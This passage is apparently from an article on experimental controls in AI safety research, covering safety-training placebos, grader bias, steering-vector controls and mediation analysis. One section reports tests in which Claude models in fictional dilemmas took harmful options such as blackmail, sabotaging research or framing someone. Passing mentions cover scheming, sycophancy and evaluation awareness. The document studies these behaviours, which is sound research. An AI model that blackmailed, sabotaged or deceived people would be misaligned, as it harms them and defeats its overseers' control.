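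As with the class request, suppressing a behaviour in ordinary use does not remove it. In experiments on Qwen2.5 models, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that suppressed behaviour returned most strongly under prompts that produced internal activations similar to those from the inoculated training prompts. This correlation does not establish that the activations cause the behaviour to return.

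### Training Claude on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared several ways to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, an AI agent has a strong goal and an opportunity to pursue it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22 per cent of cases. The table gives the rates after further training.

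| Training data | Size (million tokens) | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
| Similar dilemmas, option not taken | 30 | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasons | about 30 | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasons | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

The researchers produced the reasons by adding an instruction about values to the system prompt, collecting the model's responses, and removing the instruction before training. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma rather than the AI, and the AI gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave.

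The plain responses come close to a placebo for the hypothesis that reasons matter, although none of these conditions is called one. They involve the same kind of dilemma and also avoid the harmful option, so the 12-point difference is roughly the content effect of the reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set, so the number of examples does not explain the difference, though the length of the responses might contribute. The most effective instruction also combined several values, including honesty, transparency and deference to human decisions, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered.

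The advice data provide a second partial control. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the rate of harmful choices was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. But a rewrite can also make a response clearer, longer or more thorough. In a placebo rewrite, Claude would try to improve each response without being given the constitution.

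The missing placebo is an equally large set of equally careful advice on subjects without an ethical conflict, such as the choice between two database designs. If training on it also lowered the rate substantially, thoughtful answers in general might be responsible. A similar placebo is missing for anti-scheming training, which aims to stop models from secretly pursuing their own goals, and for training on documents about evaluations.

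Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems. In one series, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The basic comparison for the stories was a model that skipped this stage, so it had less training as well as no stories. Many of the stories showed an AI with healthy boundaries and a calm response to criticism, but the researchers acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI might suffice. Training on stories of the same length without any AI would test whether fiction alone has an effect, and training on stories about an unremarkable AI would test whether the AI's good conduct matters.

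Seemingly superficial changes can matter in safety training. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to ordinary safety exercises. Performance on the dilemmas improved faster, even though the users' requests stayed the same and the tools were useless for them. Some system prompts also included attempts to justify a harmful request, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the unused tools.

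### Better scores on one test

Training on cases like those in the test lowered the rate of harmful choices in that test but did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues see the test's dilemmas as a sample of a broader problem. In their view, the original model fell back on patterns from fiction and other pretraining text because its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. Training on near copies of the dilemmas taught it what to do in such stories without changing how it behaved elsewhere.

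The advice data looked much less like the test, and the model trained on them had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in an older version of the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas like those in the test, almost never used blackmail. But it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, although the two models differ in many other ways.

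Even a perfect placebo would not reveal this problem if the experimenter used only the original test. The reasoned responses would outperform the plain ones because of their content, but the effect might be confined to fictional dilemmas. Each condition therefore needs at least one test that resembles its training data and one that does not.

### Whether graders reward longer refusals

Safety studies often use a language model to grade answers, and its scores may depend on their form. İşcan's dummy output, for example, earned half marks for headings alone. This risk is particularly relevant to Zhang and colleagues' comparison of fixed refusals with a method that trains models to explain why a request is harmful. Among answers counted as refusals, those from the explanatory model averaged 71 words and those from the fixed-refusal model averaged 17. If the grader gave higher scores to long,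 concerned-sounding answers, the explanatory model would look safer than it was.

Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing each harmful request with either a terse refusal or a refusal padded with empty text. The grader gave both the safest score, 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Padding could not have improved on the terse refusal's score, so the test shows only that padding does not make a clear refusal score worse.

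The models' real refusals have the same limitation, because 96.3 per cent of the 998 refusals already received the safest score. The averages for the explanatory and fixed-refusal models were both 1.09. Longer refusals tended to score slightly worse, which is some evidence against a preference for length. A more informative control would add the same empty warnings to answers that score 3 or 4, where a lenient grader has room to improve the score.

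Results from other graders partly support the method. Llama Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe content, classified 35.6 per cent of the explanatory model's answers as unsafe, compared with 44.6 per cent for the fixed-refusal model. A separate rubric measured how often answers contained usable harmful details. The explanatory model's rate was lower at the main threshold (20.8 per cent against 23.5) but higher at a stricter threshold that counted only more specific details (5.2 per cent against 4.0).

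The graders also gave conflicting results for the model that had received no safety training. Llama Guard classified 92.5 per cent of its answers as unsafe, about twice the figure for the fixed-refusal model. But it scored slightly better than the fixed-refusal model on StrongREJECT, which measures how convincing and specific a harmful answer is (0.261 against 0.290, where lower is safer), possibly because its answers were unsafe but not very useful. An experimenter using only Llama Guard could have reported that training on fixed refusals roughly halved the harm, while one using only StrongREJECT could have reported a slight increase.

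## Random-direction controls for activation steering

A common method of activation steering, contrastive activation addition, builds the steering vector from pairs of opposite answers to the same question. To steer refusals, a researcher runs the model on each request twice, once with a refusal and once with a compliant answer, and records the activations at one layer. Subtracting one set from the other removes much of what the two runs share, such as the topic of the request. The steering vector is the average difference over N pairs:

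v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations for the refusal and the compliant answer to request i. When the model answers a new request, the software adds αv to the activations at that layer for each generated token. A positive α should make refusals more likely and a negative α less likely, and a larger magnitude changes the activations more.

A steering vector might make refusals more common even if it doesn't represent refusal, because any push of that size might disturb the later layers enough to change the model's behaviour. This matters for safety research, where some experimenters use steering to suppress evaluation awareness. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) warns that vectors for harmless concepts can change how a model responds to unsafe requests.

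In a steering experiment, the content is the vector's direction, and the form is the act of adding a vector of that size to the activations. A placebo is therefore a vector of the same size that points in another direction. The table lists four kinds of placebo, roughly from the weakest control to the strongest.

| Control vector | What it shares with the steering vector | Explanation it can rule out |
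|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | The size of the push | Any push of this size has the effect |
| Built from shuffled labels | The examples and the calculation | The examples have the effect whichever answer counts as positive |
| Random, equal disturbance | The change in the model's output on unrelated prompts | Any equally disruptive push has the effect |
| Built for another task, equal length | The size and a meaningful direction | Any meaningful direction has the effect |

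### One random vector

A random vector can itself have a sizeable effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model write stories, and measured the share of main events that changed relations between characters. For the steering vector, they used the direction learned by a simple classifier, which they had trained to predict from the activations whether the next event would be social.

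At the two highest strengths, adding the steering vector raised the share of social events by 17.13 and 26.07 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24.36 and 32.70 points. A random vector of equal length lowered the share by 6.58 and 7.81 points. Both of the random vector's effects were statistically significant, but they represent only one random draw, tested at two strengths.

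At the lower of these strengths, using the random vector as the baseline increases the effect of adding the steering vector from 17.13 to 23.70 points and reduces the effect of subtracting it from 24.36 to 17.78. Another random vector might have raised the share of social events and shifted both estimates the other way. The steering effects here are large enough that such shifts don't change the conclusion, but with a weaker steering vector, the conclusion could depend on which random vector was drawn.

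Reversing the steering vector is a useful further check. In OLMo, adding and subtracting the vector had opposite effects. In a pilot with a Gemma model, however, both lowered the share of social events at a medium strength, by 11.68 and 13.88 points respectively. Most of the stories also became incoherent, so the vector was probably damaging the model's writing in general.

Drawing more random vectors gives a better estimate of the range of effects they produce and allows for stronger evidence that a steering vector differs from them. If a steering vector is no different from n random ones, it has a 1 in n + 1 chance of having the largest effect. With 20 draws, this chance is about 4.8 per cent, so a steering vector that beats all 20 only just meets the usual 5 per cent threshold.

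### Twenty draws and two different results

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used three controls: equal-length, shuffled-label and equal-disturbance vectors, with 20 draws of each. The study covered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with users whatever the truth). Each question had two opposite answers, and Raj measured the share of their combined probability that went to the answer showing the behaviour. Across 109 settings, steering moved this share in the intended direction by an average of 12.4 percentage points. The average for each control was less than 0.5 percentage points.

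These near-zero averages are weaker evidence than they appear because large effects can cancel out. A random vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. Raj also steered each behaviour both up and down, so a vector that always made refusals more common would count as a gain in one case and a loss in the other. A more informative measure is how often the steering vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its own 20 controls. This happened in 105 of the 109 settings with equal-length vectors, 92 with equal-disturbance vectors and 79 with shuffled labels. Raj treats these counts as descriptive because 20 draws give only a rough estimate of such a high percentile.

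A study of X-ray diagnosis had much less favourable results. In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether 624 chest X-rays showed pneumonia. They built one steering vector from statements that affirmed or denied pneumonia, and another from X-rays with and without it. They built a third from affirmative and negative phrases unrelated to disease, to test whether a general tendency to say yes would have the same effect.

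The outcome was the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. For the model CheXOne, the scores for all three vectors fell within or near the range for 20 random vectors. For MedGemma, the pneumonia statements raised the score from 0.576 to 0.868, but the affirmative phrases raised it to 0.873.

On this measure, a program that always answered yes would score 0.769, because 390 of the 624 X-rays showed pneumonia. If a model says yes too rarely, any vector that makes it say yes more often, even a random one, can therefore raise its score without improving its diagnoses. Farina and colleagues dealt with this by using separate images to set the threshold at which each model's output counted as a yes. MedGemma then scored 0.891 without steering and between 0.885 and 0.899 with it. Its pneumonia-statement vector had beaten the random vectors, so the vector's effect was specific,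 but it did not improve the diagnoses.

Only the third model, NV-Reason, clearly benefited from the disease vectors after this adjustment. Its score rose from 0.769 to 0.862 with the statements and 0.873 with the images. However, the starting score equals that of a program that always answers yes, and the unsteered model gave almost no probability to the words "yes" and "no". Farina and colleagues think steering partly restored the model's ability to answer in the required format.

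The two studies are compatible. Raj limited how much a vector could harm the model's general abilities and steered in both directions, so that any general drift towards one answer cancelled out. Farina and colleagues optimised for the highest F1 score and tried much larger strengths without such a limit. In both studies, the researchers chose the layer and strength that suited the steering vector, then used the same layer for the controls. This favours the steering vector, which makes the overlap in the X-ray study more convincing and the advantage in Raj's study somewhat less convincing. A stricter test would search for the best layer separately for each random vector.

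### Matching the disturbance and shuffling the labels

Vectors of equal length may disturb a model unequally because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match vectors by how much they change the model's output on neutral prompts. They measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities with and without the vector. For small pushes, the disturbance κ is approximately

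κ ≈ ½c²(vᵀFv)

where v is a vector of length 1, c is its strength, and F describes how sensitive the output is to pushes in each direction. If vᵀFv is nine times as large for one vector as for another, the first needs only a third of the strength to cause the same disturbance. The researcher must set each strength on the neutral prompts alone, since adjusting it on the behaviour under test could favour one of the vectors.

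Luo and colleagues tested a vector meant to make a Qwen3 model less sycophantic. It raised the score for the desired answers by 4.23 units on a log-odds scale. Random vectors that caused the same disturbance raised it by an average of 1.12, about 26 per cent as much. This gives a form effect of 1.12 and a content effect of 3.11. None of the 320 random vectors matched the steering vector's effect, so the direction mattered, but comparing the steering vector only with the unsteered model would have overstated the direction's contribution.

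The shuffled-label control vector can still point along the original steering vector. To build the control, the experimenter swaps the positive and negative answers in a random selection of pairs and then averages the differences as before. This should mostly cancel the shared direction, but some of it can remain because each pair's difference has a large component along the original vector. The experimenter then scales the remainder up to full strength. Using more pairs makes the remainder smaller, but the scaling undoes this benefit.

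Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, from 1 (the same) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). Of the 320 shuffled vectors, 25.3 per cent had a similarity above 0.5 with the steering vector. Four of them, all with a similarity above 0.80, had a larger effect than the steering vector, so the steering vector missed the study's strict threshold for beating this control.

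A shuffled vector can therefore be a placebo that still contains some of the treatment. Luo and colleagues point out that this does not invalidate the statistical test, but it makes a failure harder to interpret. If the steering vector does not stand out from the controls, its direction may be unimportant, or the controls may share that direction. This overlap might also explain why Raj's vectors stood out least against shuffled labels. Researchers can check for it by calculating the similarities between the steering and shuffled vectors, without running the model again.

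The steering vector was far from unique, since vectors with a similarity to it of only about 0.3 had on average 73 per cent of its effect. Outperforming vectors in unrelated directions therefore does not show that a steering vector has exactly the right direction.

### Vectors built for other tasks

Random directions are unlikely to correspond to anything the model uses, so they cannot show whether other meaningful directions would work as well. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this with vectors that represent a task. They gave models ten worked examples, such as English words with Spanish translations, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then added a vector built from prompts with correct examples to see whether it would restore the right answer.

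A score of 0 means no improvement, and a score of 1 means as much improvement as copying in the activations from a correct prompt at every later layer, a form of activation patching. The comparison vectors all had the same length as the target vector. Two came from the natural change, which is the difference between a model's activations with correct examples and with shuffled ones.

| Vector added | Llama 3.1, English to Spanish | Qwen 2.5, present to past tense |
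|---|---|---|
| Target task | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Natural change for the same prompt | −0.101 | 0.612 |
| Average natural change from other prompts | 0.085 | 0.613 |
| Different task | −0.028 | 0.665 |
| Random | −0.316 | 0.175 |

In Llama, only the target vector helped noticeably. In Qwen, the other three meaningful vectors did at least as well as the target vector. If the random vector had been the only control, the Qwen result would have looked like a clear success, because the target vector had three times the random vector's effect and their confidence intervals did not overlap. A researcher might have concluded that the target vector gave the model the past-tense task, even though a vector for a different task worked just as well.

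The different-task vector is the most important of these comparisons. The two natural-change vectors also carry information about the past-tense task, so their success does not show that the task is irrelevant. However, the score may have made it easy for another task's vector to help. It compared the correct answer with another word from the same set of answers, so a vector could raise it merely by making the model pay more attention to the word in the question, without identifying the task.

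Shih and colleagues conclude that specificity depends on the model. But they tested each model on a different task, so the difference might come from the tasks. They also used only one random vector and one different-task vector per model. In Llama, the random vector had a clear negative effect, which is another reason not to treat a single random vector as neutral.

### The concept in a vector's name

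Even a vector that beats all these controls may not work through the concept it is named after. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from multiple-choice questions about whether behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. In the prompts used to build the vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters. If A now means expected and C means normal, a vector that encodes the concept "expected" should favour A, but one that encodes the letter C should still favour C.

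On average across four models, the vectors mostly affected the scores for the answer letters rather than for their original meanings. Over five reassignments of letters to meanings, the vectors raised the score for the original target letter, relative to the letter they were built to disfavour, by 3.00 to 4.13 units. The corresponding change for the original meanings ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. Gao and colleagues had already subtracted the effects of random vectors of equal length, but that control could not have revealed the problem because the effects on letters and concepts both depend on the vector's direction.

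This result did not hold in every case, so each vector needs its own test. In a larger test that also varied the symbols and the order of the options, the Qwen model followed the meanings more than the letters. On a dataset of moral judgements, the average effect followed the meanings under every reassignment.

Luo and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in their vectors against sycophancy. They wrote two prompts about each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They tested two models with two scoring methods. In all four combinations, steering improved the score when the user was wrong, which would normally count as a success. In three, it also lowered the score when the user was right. This suggests that the vectors made the models disagree with users in general instead of correcting mistakes.

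When people rated the models' free-text answers, however, the DeepSeek model stated the correct fact 17.2 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, with no loss when the user was right. The evidence that a vector controls the behaviour it is named after can therefore also depend on how the researcher measures that behaviour. Raj found that adding and subtracting the hallucination vector both slightly increased hallucination in free text, although they had opposite effects on multiple-choice questions.

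Specificity therefore shows that a vector's direction matters, but not which concept the vector works through. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors in clearly different directions can produce the same outputs, so behaviour alone cannot show that any one of them represents the concept. Identifying the concept matters when a developer relies on it to predict what the vector will do in new settings. It may not matter if the developer has already tested the vector in the setting where it will be used.

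Specificity also doesn't show that a vector reproduces what the model does without steering. Shih and colleagues' Llama vector was highly specific, but 26 times as long as the typical change in activations between shuffled and correct examples. When they shortened it to that typical length, its score fell from 0.824 to 0.017. Copying the activation from the correct prompt into that one layer had no detectable effect. The vector produced the right translations, but apparently not by recreating the state that correct examples produce at that layer.

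## Mediation analysis: definitions, assumptions and ways to measure

Suppose a developer adds a safety reminder to an agent's system prompt, and the rate of harmful actions falls from 30 to 18 per cent. The agent also lists the risks of a task more often before it acts. The lists may explain the fall, or the reminder may work in some other way, for example by ruling out certain commands. Mediation analysis estimates how much of the fall is due to the lists. If they explain most of it, the developer could require one in every run and perhaps drop the reminder.

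### Direct and indirect effects

Let Y(a, m) be the outcome of a task, where a is 1 with the reminder and 0 without it, and m is the state of the mediator, here the risk list or its absence. M(a) is the state that the mediator takes by itself under a. Y(1, M(0)) is therefore the outcome when the agent has the reminder but only the list, if any, that it would have written without it. Four effects follow:

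Total effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

Controlled direct effect at m = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]

Natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

Natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

An ordinary experiment measures the total effect. The controlled direct effect is the difference between runs with and without the reminder when the experimenter holds the mediator in the same state in every task, such as "no list". The natural direct effect is the same difference when the mediator is held in the state it would have without the reminder, which can vary from task to task. The natural indirect effect is the change in outcome when the agent gets no reminder but the mediator is put in the state it would have had with one.

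Robins and Greenland (1992) introduced the natural direct effect in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, calling it "pure". Pearl (2001) kept the definition in *Direct and Indirect Effects* but named it "natural". Pearl illustrates the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, who would take no aspirin without it. It does have a controlled direct effect if a doctor makes the patient take aspirin with or without the drug.

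The choice between the controlled and natural direct effects depends on what the developer is deciding. A developer who plans to require a risk list in every run needs the controlled direct effect with a list, which is what the reminder would still add. The natural direct effect is the one to use for finding out whether the reminder would work if it stopped prompting lists.

### Why the indirect share can have two values

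To measure the two natural effects, the experimenter needs two more conditions, one that combines the reminder with the lists from runs without it, and one that omits the reminder but uses the lists from runs with it. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Reminder | Risk lists | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | As without the reminder | 30% |
| Present | As without the reminder | 26% |
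| Absent | As with the reminder | 20% |
| Present | As with the reminder | 18% |

With the reminder present, the change in the lists lowers the rate from 26 to 18 per cent, so 8 of the 12 points are indirect. Without the reminder, the same change lowers it from 30 to 20 per cent, which makes the indirect share 10 of 12. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, give both ways of dividing the total:

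−12 = −8 (total indirect) − 4 (pure direct)

−12 = −10 (pure indirect) − 2 (total direct)

The natural effects defined above are the two pure ones. They add up to −14 points, 2 more than the total fall.

The discrepancy arises because the reminder and the lists interact. Suppose the agent lists risks in 25 per cent of tasks without the reminder and 75 per cent with it. A list lowers the rate of harmful actions by 20 points without the reminder (from 35 to 15 per cent) and by 16 points with the reminder (from 30 to 14 per cent). The reminder adds lists to half of all tasks, so the extra lists prevent 0.5 × 20 = 10 harmful actions per hundred tasks using the first effect or 0.5 × 16 = 8 using the second, and neither figure is more correct.

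The same rates give the controlled direct effects. The reminder lowers harm by 5 points when there is no list and by 1 point when there is one. The natural direct effect is their average, weighted by how often each case occurs without the reminder: 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4 points.

In a linear model without interaction, both orders give the same answer, and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Even then, expressing the indirect effect as a percentage of the total can mislead if the two effects have opposite signs, so it is safer to report the effects themselves. Pearl cites a birth-control pill that is suspected of causing thrombosis but also prevents pregnancies, which make thrombosis more likely. If the pill caused three cases directly and prevented two by preventing pregnancies, the total effect would be one extra case, and the indirect share would be minus 200 per cent.

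### How a hidden common cause misleads

An experimenter who only observes the mediator needs strong assumptions to estimate these effects. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, use sequential ignorability, which has two parts. The intervention must be as good as randomly assigned among cases with the same prior characteristics. The state of the mediator must be as good as random among cases that share both those characteristics and the intervention they received.

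Random assignment of the intervention guarantees the first part but not the second. In an example from Imai and colleagues, 136 students watched a news report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The researchers wanted to know whether the report changed tolerance for the Klan by changing how much the students valued public order. But conservative students might value order more and, in some cases, be more sympathetic to the Klan. Political ideology would then affect both the mediator and the outcome, even though the researchers assigned the reports at random.

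The same problem can make an indirect effect appear where none exists. In another version of the reminder example, the risk lists prevent nothing, and half the tasks are of a familiar kind.

| | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent lists risks, no reminder | 40% | 10% |
| Agent lists risks, reminder | 90% | 60% |
| Harmful actions, no reminder | 10% | 50% |
| Harmful actions, reminder | 6% | 30% |

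The overall rate of harmful actions again falls from 30 to 18 per cent, and the share of tasks with a list again rises from 25 to 75 per cent. Without the reminder, 80 per cent of the tasks with a list are familiar, compared with 40 per cent of those without one. The rate of harmful actions is therefore 18 per cent with a list and 34 per cent without. An analyst who does not know about familiarity would conclude that a list prevents 16 harmful actions per hundred tasks, and that the extra lists account for 0.5 × 16 = 8 points of the 12-point fall, when in fact they account for none of it.

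Recording how familiar each task is would solve this problem, but the analyst cannot know whether other common causes remain. Imai and colleagues note that researchers cannot directly test sequential ignorability from the data, even in a randomised experiment. They recommend a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how the estimate would change if there were a hidden common cause of a given strength.

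Adjusting for a measured common cause does not in general recover the natural effects if the intervention itself changed that cause. For example, the reminder might make the agent read more files, which leads to both more lists and fewer mistakes.

### Splitting the treatment

Natural effects are also conceptually difficult because they involve Y(1, M(0)), the outcome under treatment with the mediator at the value it would take without treatment. No patient can both take a drug and not take it. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) argues that a natural direct effect is empirically meaningful only if it is clear how someone could carry out the intervention in practice.

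Robins and Richardson proposed a solution in 2010, now known as separable effects. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) explains that this approach assumes the treatment has two components, one that affects the outcome only through the mediator and one that affects it without changing the mediator. An experimenter who can give each component separately does not need to manipulate the mediator. Suppose that nicotine caused heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that nothing else in cigarettes affected blood pressure. A trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would then measure the effect of smoking that does not go through blood pressure. Robins and colleagues see this as a way to turn questions about mediation into trials that someone could run.

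The approach suits prompts because an experimenter can often separate a prompt's form from its content. Suppose the form of the safety reminder, a prominent block of rules, only makes the agent list risks, while the content only stops certain actions directly. A matched placebo with unrelated rules would then produce as many lists as the full reminder and a harm rate of 20 per cent. The safety rules written as one plain sentence would produce no extra lists and a harm rate of 26 per cent. The four conditions that test whether the effects of form and content are additive would also measure the direct and indirect effects.

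The experimenter can check part of the assumption by counting lists. If lists are more common with the plain sentence than with no reminder, the content affects the mediator too. To test whether the form also prevents harm without the lists, counting is not enough, and the experimenter would have to control the lists in the placebo condition.

### Regression on a measured feature

When researchers cannot control a mediator, they can measure it and fit two regressions. The first estimates how much the intervention changes the mediator, and the second estimates how the outcome depends on the intervention and the mediator. In the simplest linear case, the indirect effect is the change in the mediator multiplied by the mediator's coefficient in the second regression.

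Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, used mediation analysis to examine the role of document length in a field experiment at the retailer Gap. They asked 194 pairs of employees to write a plan with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Half the pairs worked however they liked. The others had to discuss the plan in an online meeting and then have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. GPT-4o-mini graded the plans out of 22 points.

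Plans written under the protocol scored 4.96 points lower and were shorter, averaging 454 words instead of 740. The analysis attributes 1.61 points of the difference, or 32.6 per cent (interval 17.7 to 52.8), to word count. This implies about 0.56 points per 100 words.

In a second task, employees worked alone after training that presented the AI either as a "thought partner" or as ordinary software. The "thought partner" group scored 0.77 points higher out of 20, and word count mediated 0.56 points of this difference, or 72.9 per cent. However, the total effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.223), so the 72.9 per cent may be a share of a difference that arose by chance.

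Farach and colleagues warn that their analysis relies on sequential ignorability, a strong assumption that may not hold. For example, pairs who knew more about the subject might have written plans that were both longer and better. The total effects are also uncertain, because all the pairs under the protocol worked in the afternoon and all the others in the morning, and because 27 per cent of the protocol pairs produced no plan, compared with 4 per cent of the others. The researchers added the mediation analysis only after noticing that the grader's scores rose with length.

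Even an accurate estimate would not explain why length matters. The grading scheme gave points for up to three opportunities and three risks, so a longer plan could score higher by including more of them. The grader might also have favoured long documents regardless of their content, and only this would be a fault in the measurement. A padding test like the one for refusals would help to distinguish the two explanations.

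AlpacaEval, an automatic ranking of chatbots, introduced a similar adjustment in 2024. It began to estimate which of two answers a grader would prefer if both were equally long. This amounts to a controlled direct effect with the difference in length fixed at zero.

### Setting the mediator by editing text

With a language model, an experimenter can often set the mediator instead of only measuring it. For the risk lists, the experimenter runs every task with and without the reminder and saves the text the agent writes before its first action. The experimenter then swaps the texts, so that the agent with the reminder continues from the text written without it, and vice versa. The swapped runs give the rates of 26 and 20 per cent directly. All four conditions have the same mix of familiar and unfamiliar tasks, so differences between tasks cannot create a false indirect effect.

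Swapping is harder when the mediator is a property of the prompt. In *Beyond Surface Structure*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2024) used mediation analysis to test whether models respond to a question's meaning or its surface form. They treated the effect of meaning as direct and the effect of form as indirect. They selected the questions that a model answered correctly, such as "What is 50 times 20?", and edited each in two ways. One edit masked a number, which changed the meaning and the form. The other masked a nearby word such as "is", which changed the form but left the question answerable. For questions without obvious key words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the two versions.

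The estimated effect of form is the share of answers that change after the form-only edit. The estimated effect of meaning is the share that change after the edit to both form and meaning, minus the effect of form. If 90 per cent of answers changed after a number was masked (the edit to both) and 15 per cent changed after "is" was masked (the form-only edit), the estimated effect of meaning would be 75 percentage points.

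These are approximations. Measuring the indirect effect exactly would require a question that keeps its original meaning with the number masked, which is impossible because masking the number removes that meaning. The form-only edit, which masks "is" instead, is a substitute that works much like a matched paraphrase. How good a substitute it is depends on whether masking "is" disturbs the model about as much as masking a number would, apart from the loss of meaning.

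Han and colleagues argue that their set-up satisfies sequential ignorability because their causal diagram contains all the relevant variables and treats meaning and form as independent. But drawing a diagram cannot establish that it includes every relevant variable. They also acknowledge that changing the meaning always changes the form, which is hard to reconcile with independence.

They tested 12 models on five sets of questions about arithmetic, logic, words and common sense. Meaning had a positive effect in most cases, and the effect was generally larger in more accurate models. The GPT and Claude models depended more on meaning than on form, while the Llama models were more sensitive to form, though less so as they grew larger. The newest models tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, were from 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest, and the comparison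 between open and closed models is no guide to those of late 2026.

The score shows that an answer depends on the key words, but not how the model uses them. Han and colleagues describe it as a measure of comprehension, but a program that looked up memorised products by matching the two numbers would also change its answer if one were missing. The score was more informative when the researchers trained Llama 3 to classify comments as toxic, using data in which mentions of identity groups were increasingly correlated with toxicity. On comments that fitted this pattern, accuracy stayed high while the score fell, which suggests that the score can detect a shortcut that accuracy misses.

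### Setting internal activations

The mediator can also be inside the model. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used this approach to study gender bias in several models, mainly versions of GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. The paper defines the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, about 93 in this example.

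To measure the indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" but set part of the model to the activations it has when the word is "man". For the direct effect, they used "man" and held that part at its activations for "nurse". The part could be a single neuron, an attention head (a component that passes information between words) or a group of either.

The attention-head experiments used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. Setting 10 of the 144 heads in the small GPT-2 model had as much effect as setting all of them. The heads' direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which suggests little interaction between these heads and the rest of the model.

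For neurons, by contrast, the effects of setting each one separately in the small model summed to 4.0, but setting them all at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another. Part of the gap may arise because effects are measured as changes in a ratio, and such changes multiply. If 50 neurons each independently raised the ratio by 10 per cent, their separate effects would sum to 5, but together they would multiply the ratio by 117, an effect of 116. However, Vig and colleagues report that their findings hold for other measures too. The separate effects of many components need not add up to their joint effect, so a list of percentages by component can be very misleading.

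Researchers now usually call this technique activation patching. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, describe a common version with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The capital of Italy is", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the model's representation of the subject, "Italy", which makes the answer "Rome" less likely.
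3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but sets one component to its saved activation from the clean run.

The indirect effect of that component is the probability of "Rome" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If the probabilities were 80 per cent in the clean run, 10 per cent in the corrupted run and 50 per cent in the restored run, the indirect effect would be 40 of the 70 percentage points lost.

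Modica and colleagues applied this to SpiritLM, a model that processes both text and speech. Restoring components at the subject's position had strong effects with written questions, much as in the text-only model SpiritLM is built on, but the effects were much weaker and more spread out with spoken questions. Modica and colleagues conclude that the mechanism for recalling facts only partly carries over to speech, though they cannot tell whether this reflects the model itself or problems in their method, such as errors in matching speech to words.

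A patch can carry several kinds of information at once, so it needs its own control. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, copied activations between arithmetic questions with different numbers. A large effect could mean that a component carried either the question's numbers or its result. They therefore repeated the test with pairs of questions that had different numbers but the same result, such as 25 plus 7 and 14 plus 18.

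In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, patching certain components in the middle and later layers had a large effect when the questions had different results, but a much smaller one when the results were the same. These components therefore seem to carry information about the result. The attention components with the largest effects were in the same layers in both tests, which suggests that they carry the numbers. The questions with equal results act as a matched placebo for the patch because they keep the copying and the change of numbers but remove the change of result.

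### What exact control leaves uncertain

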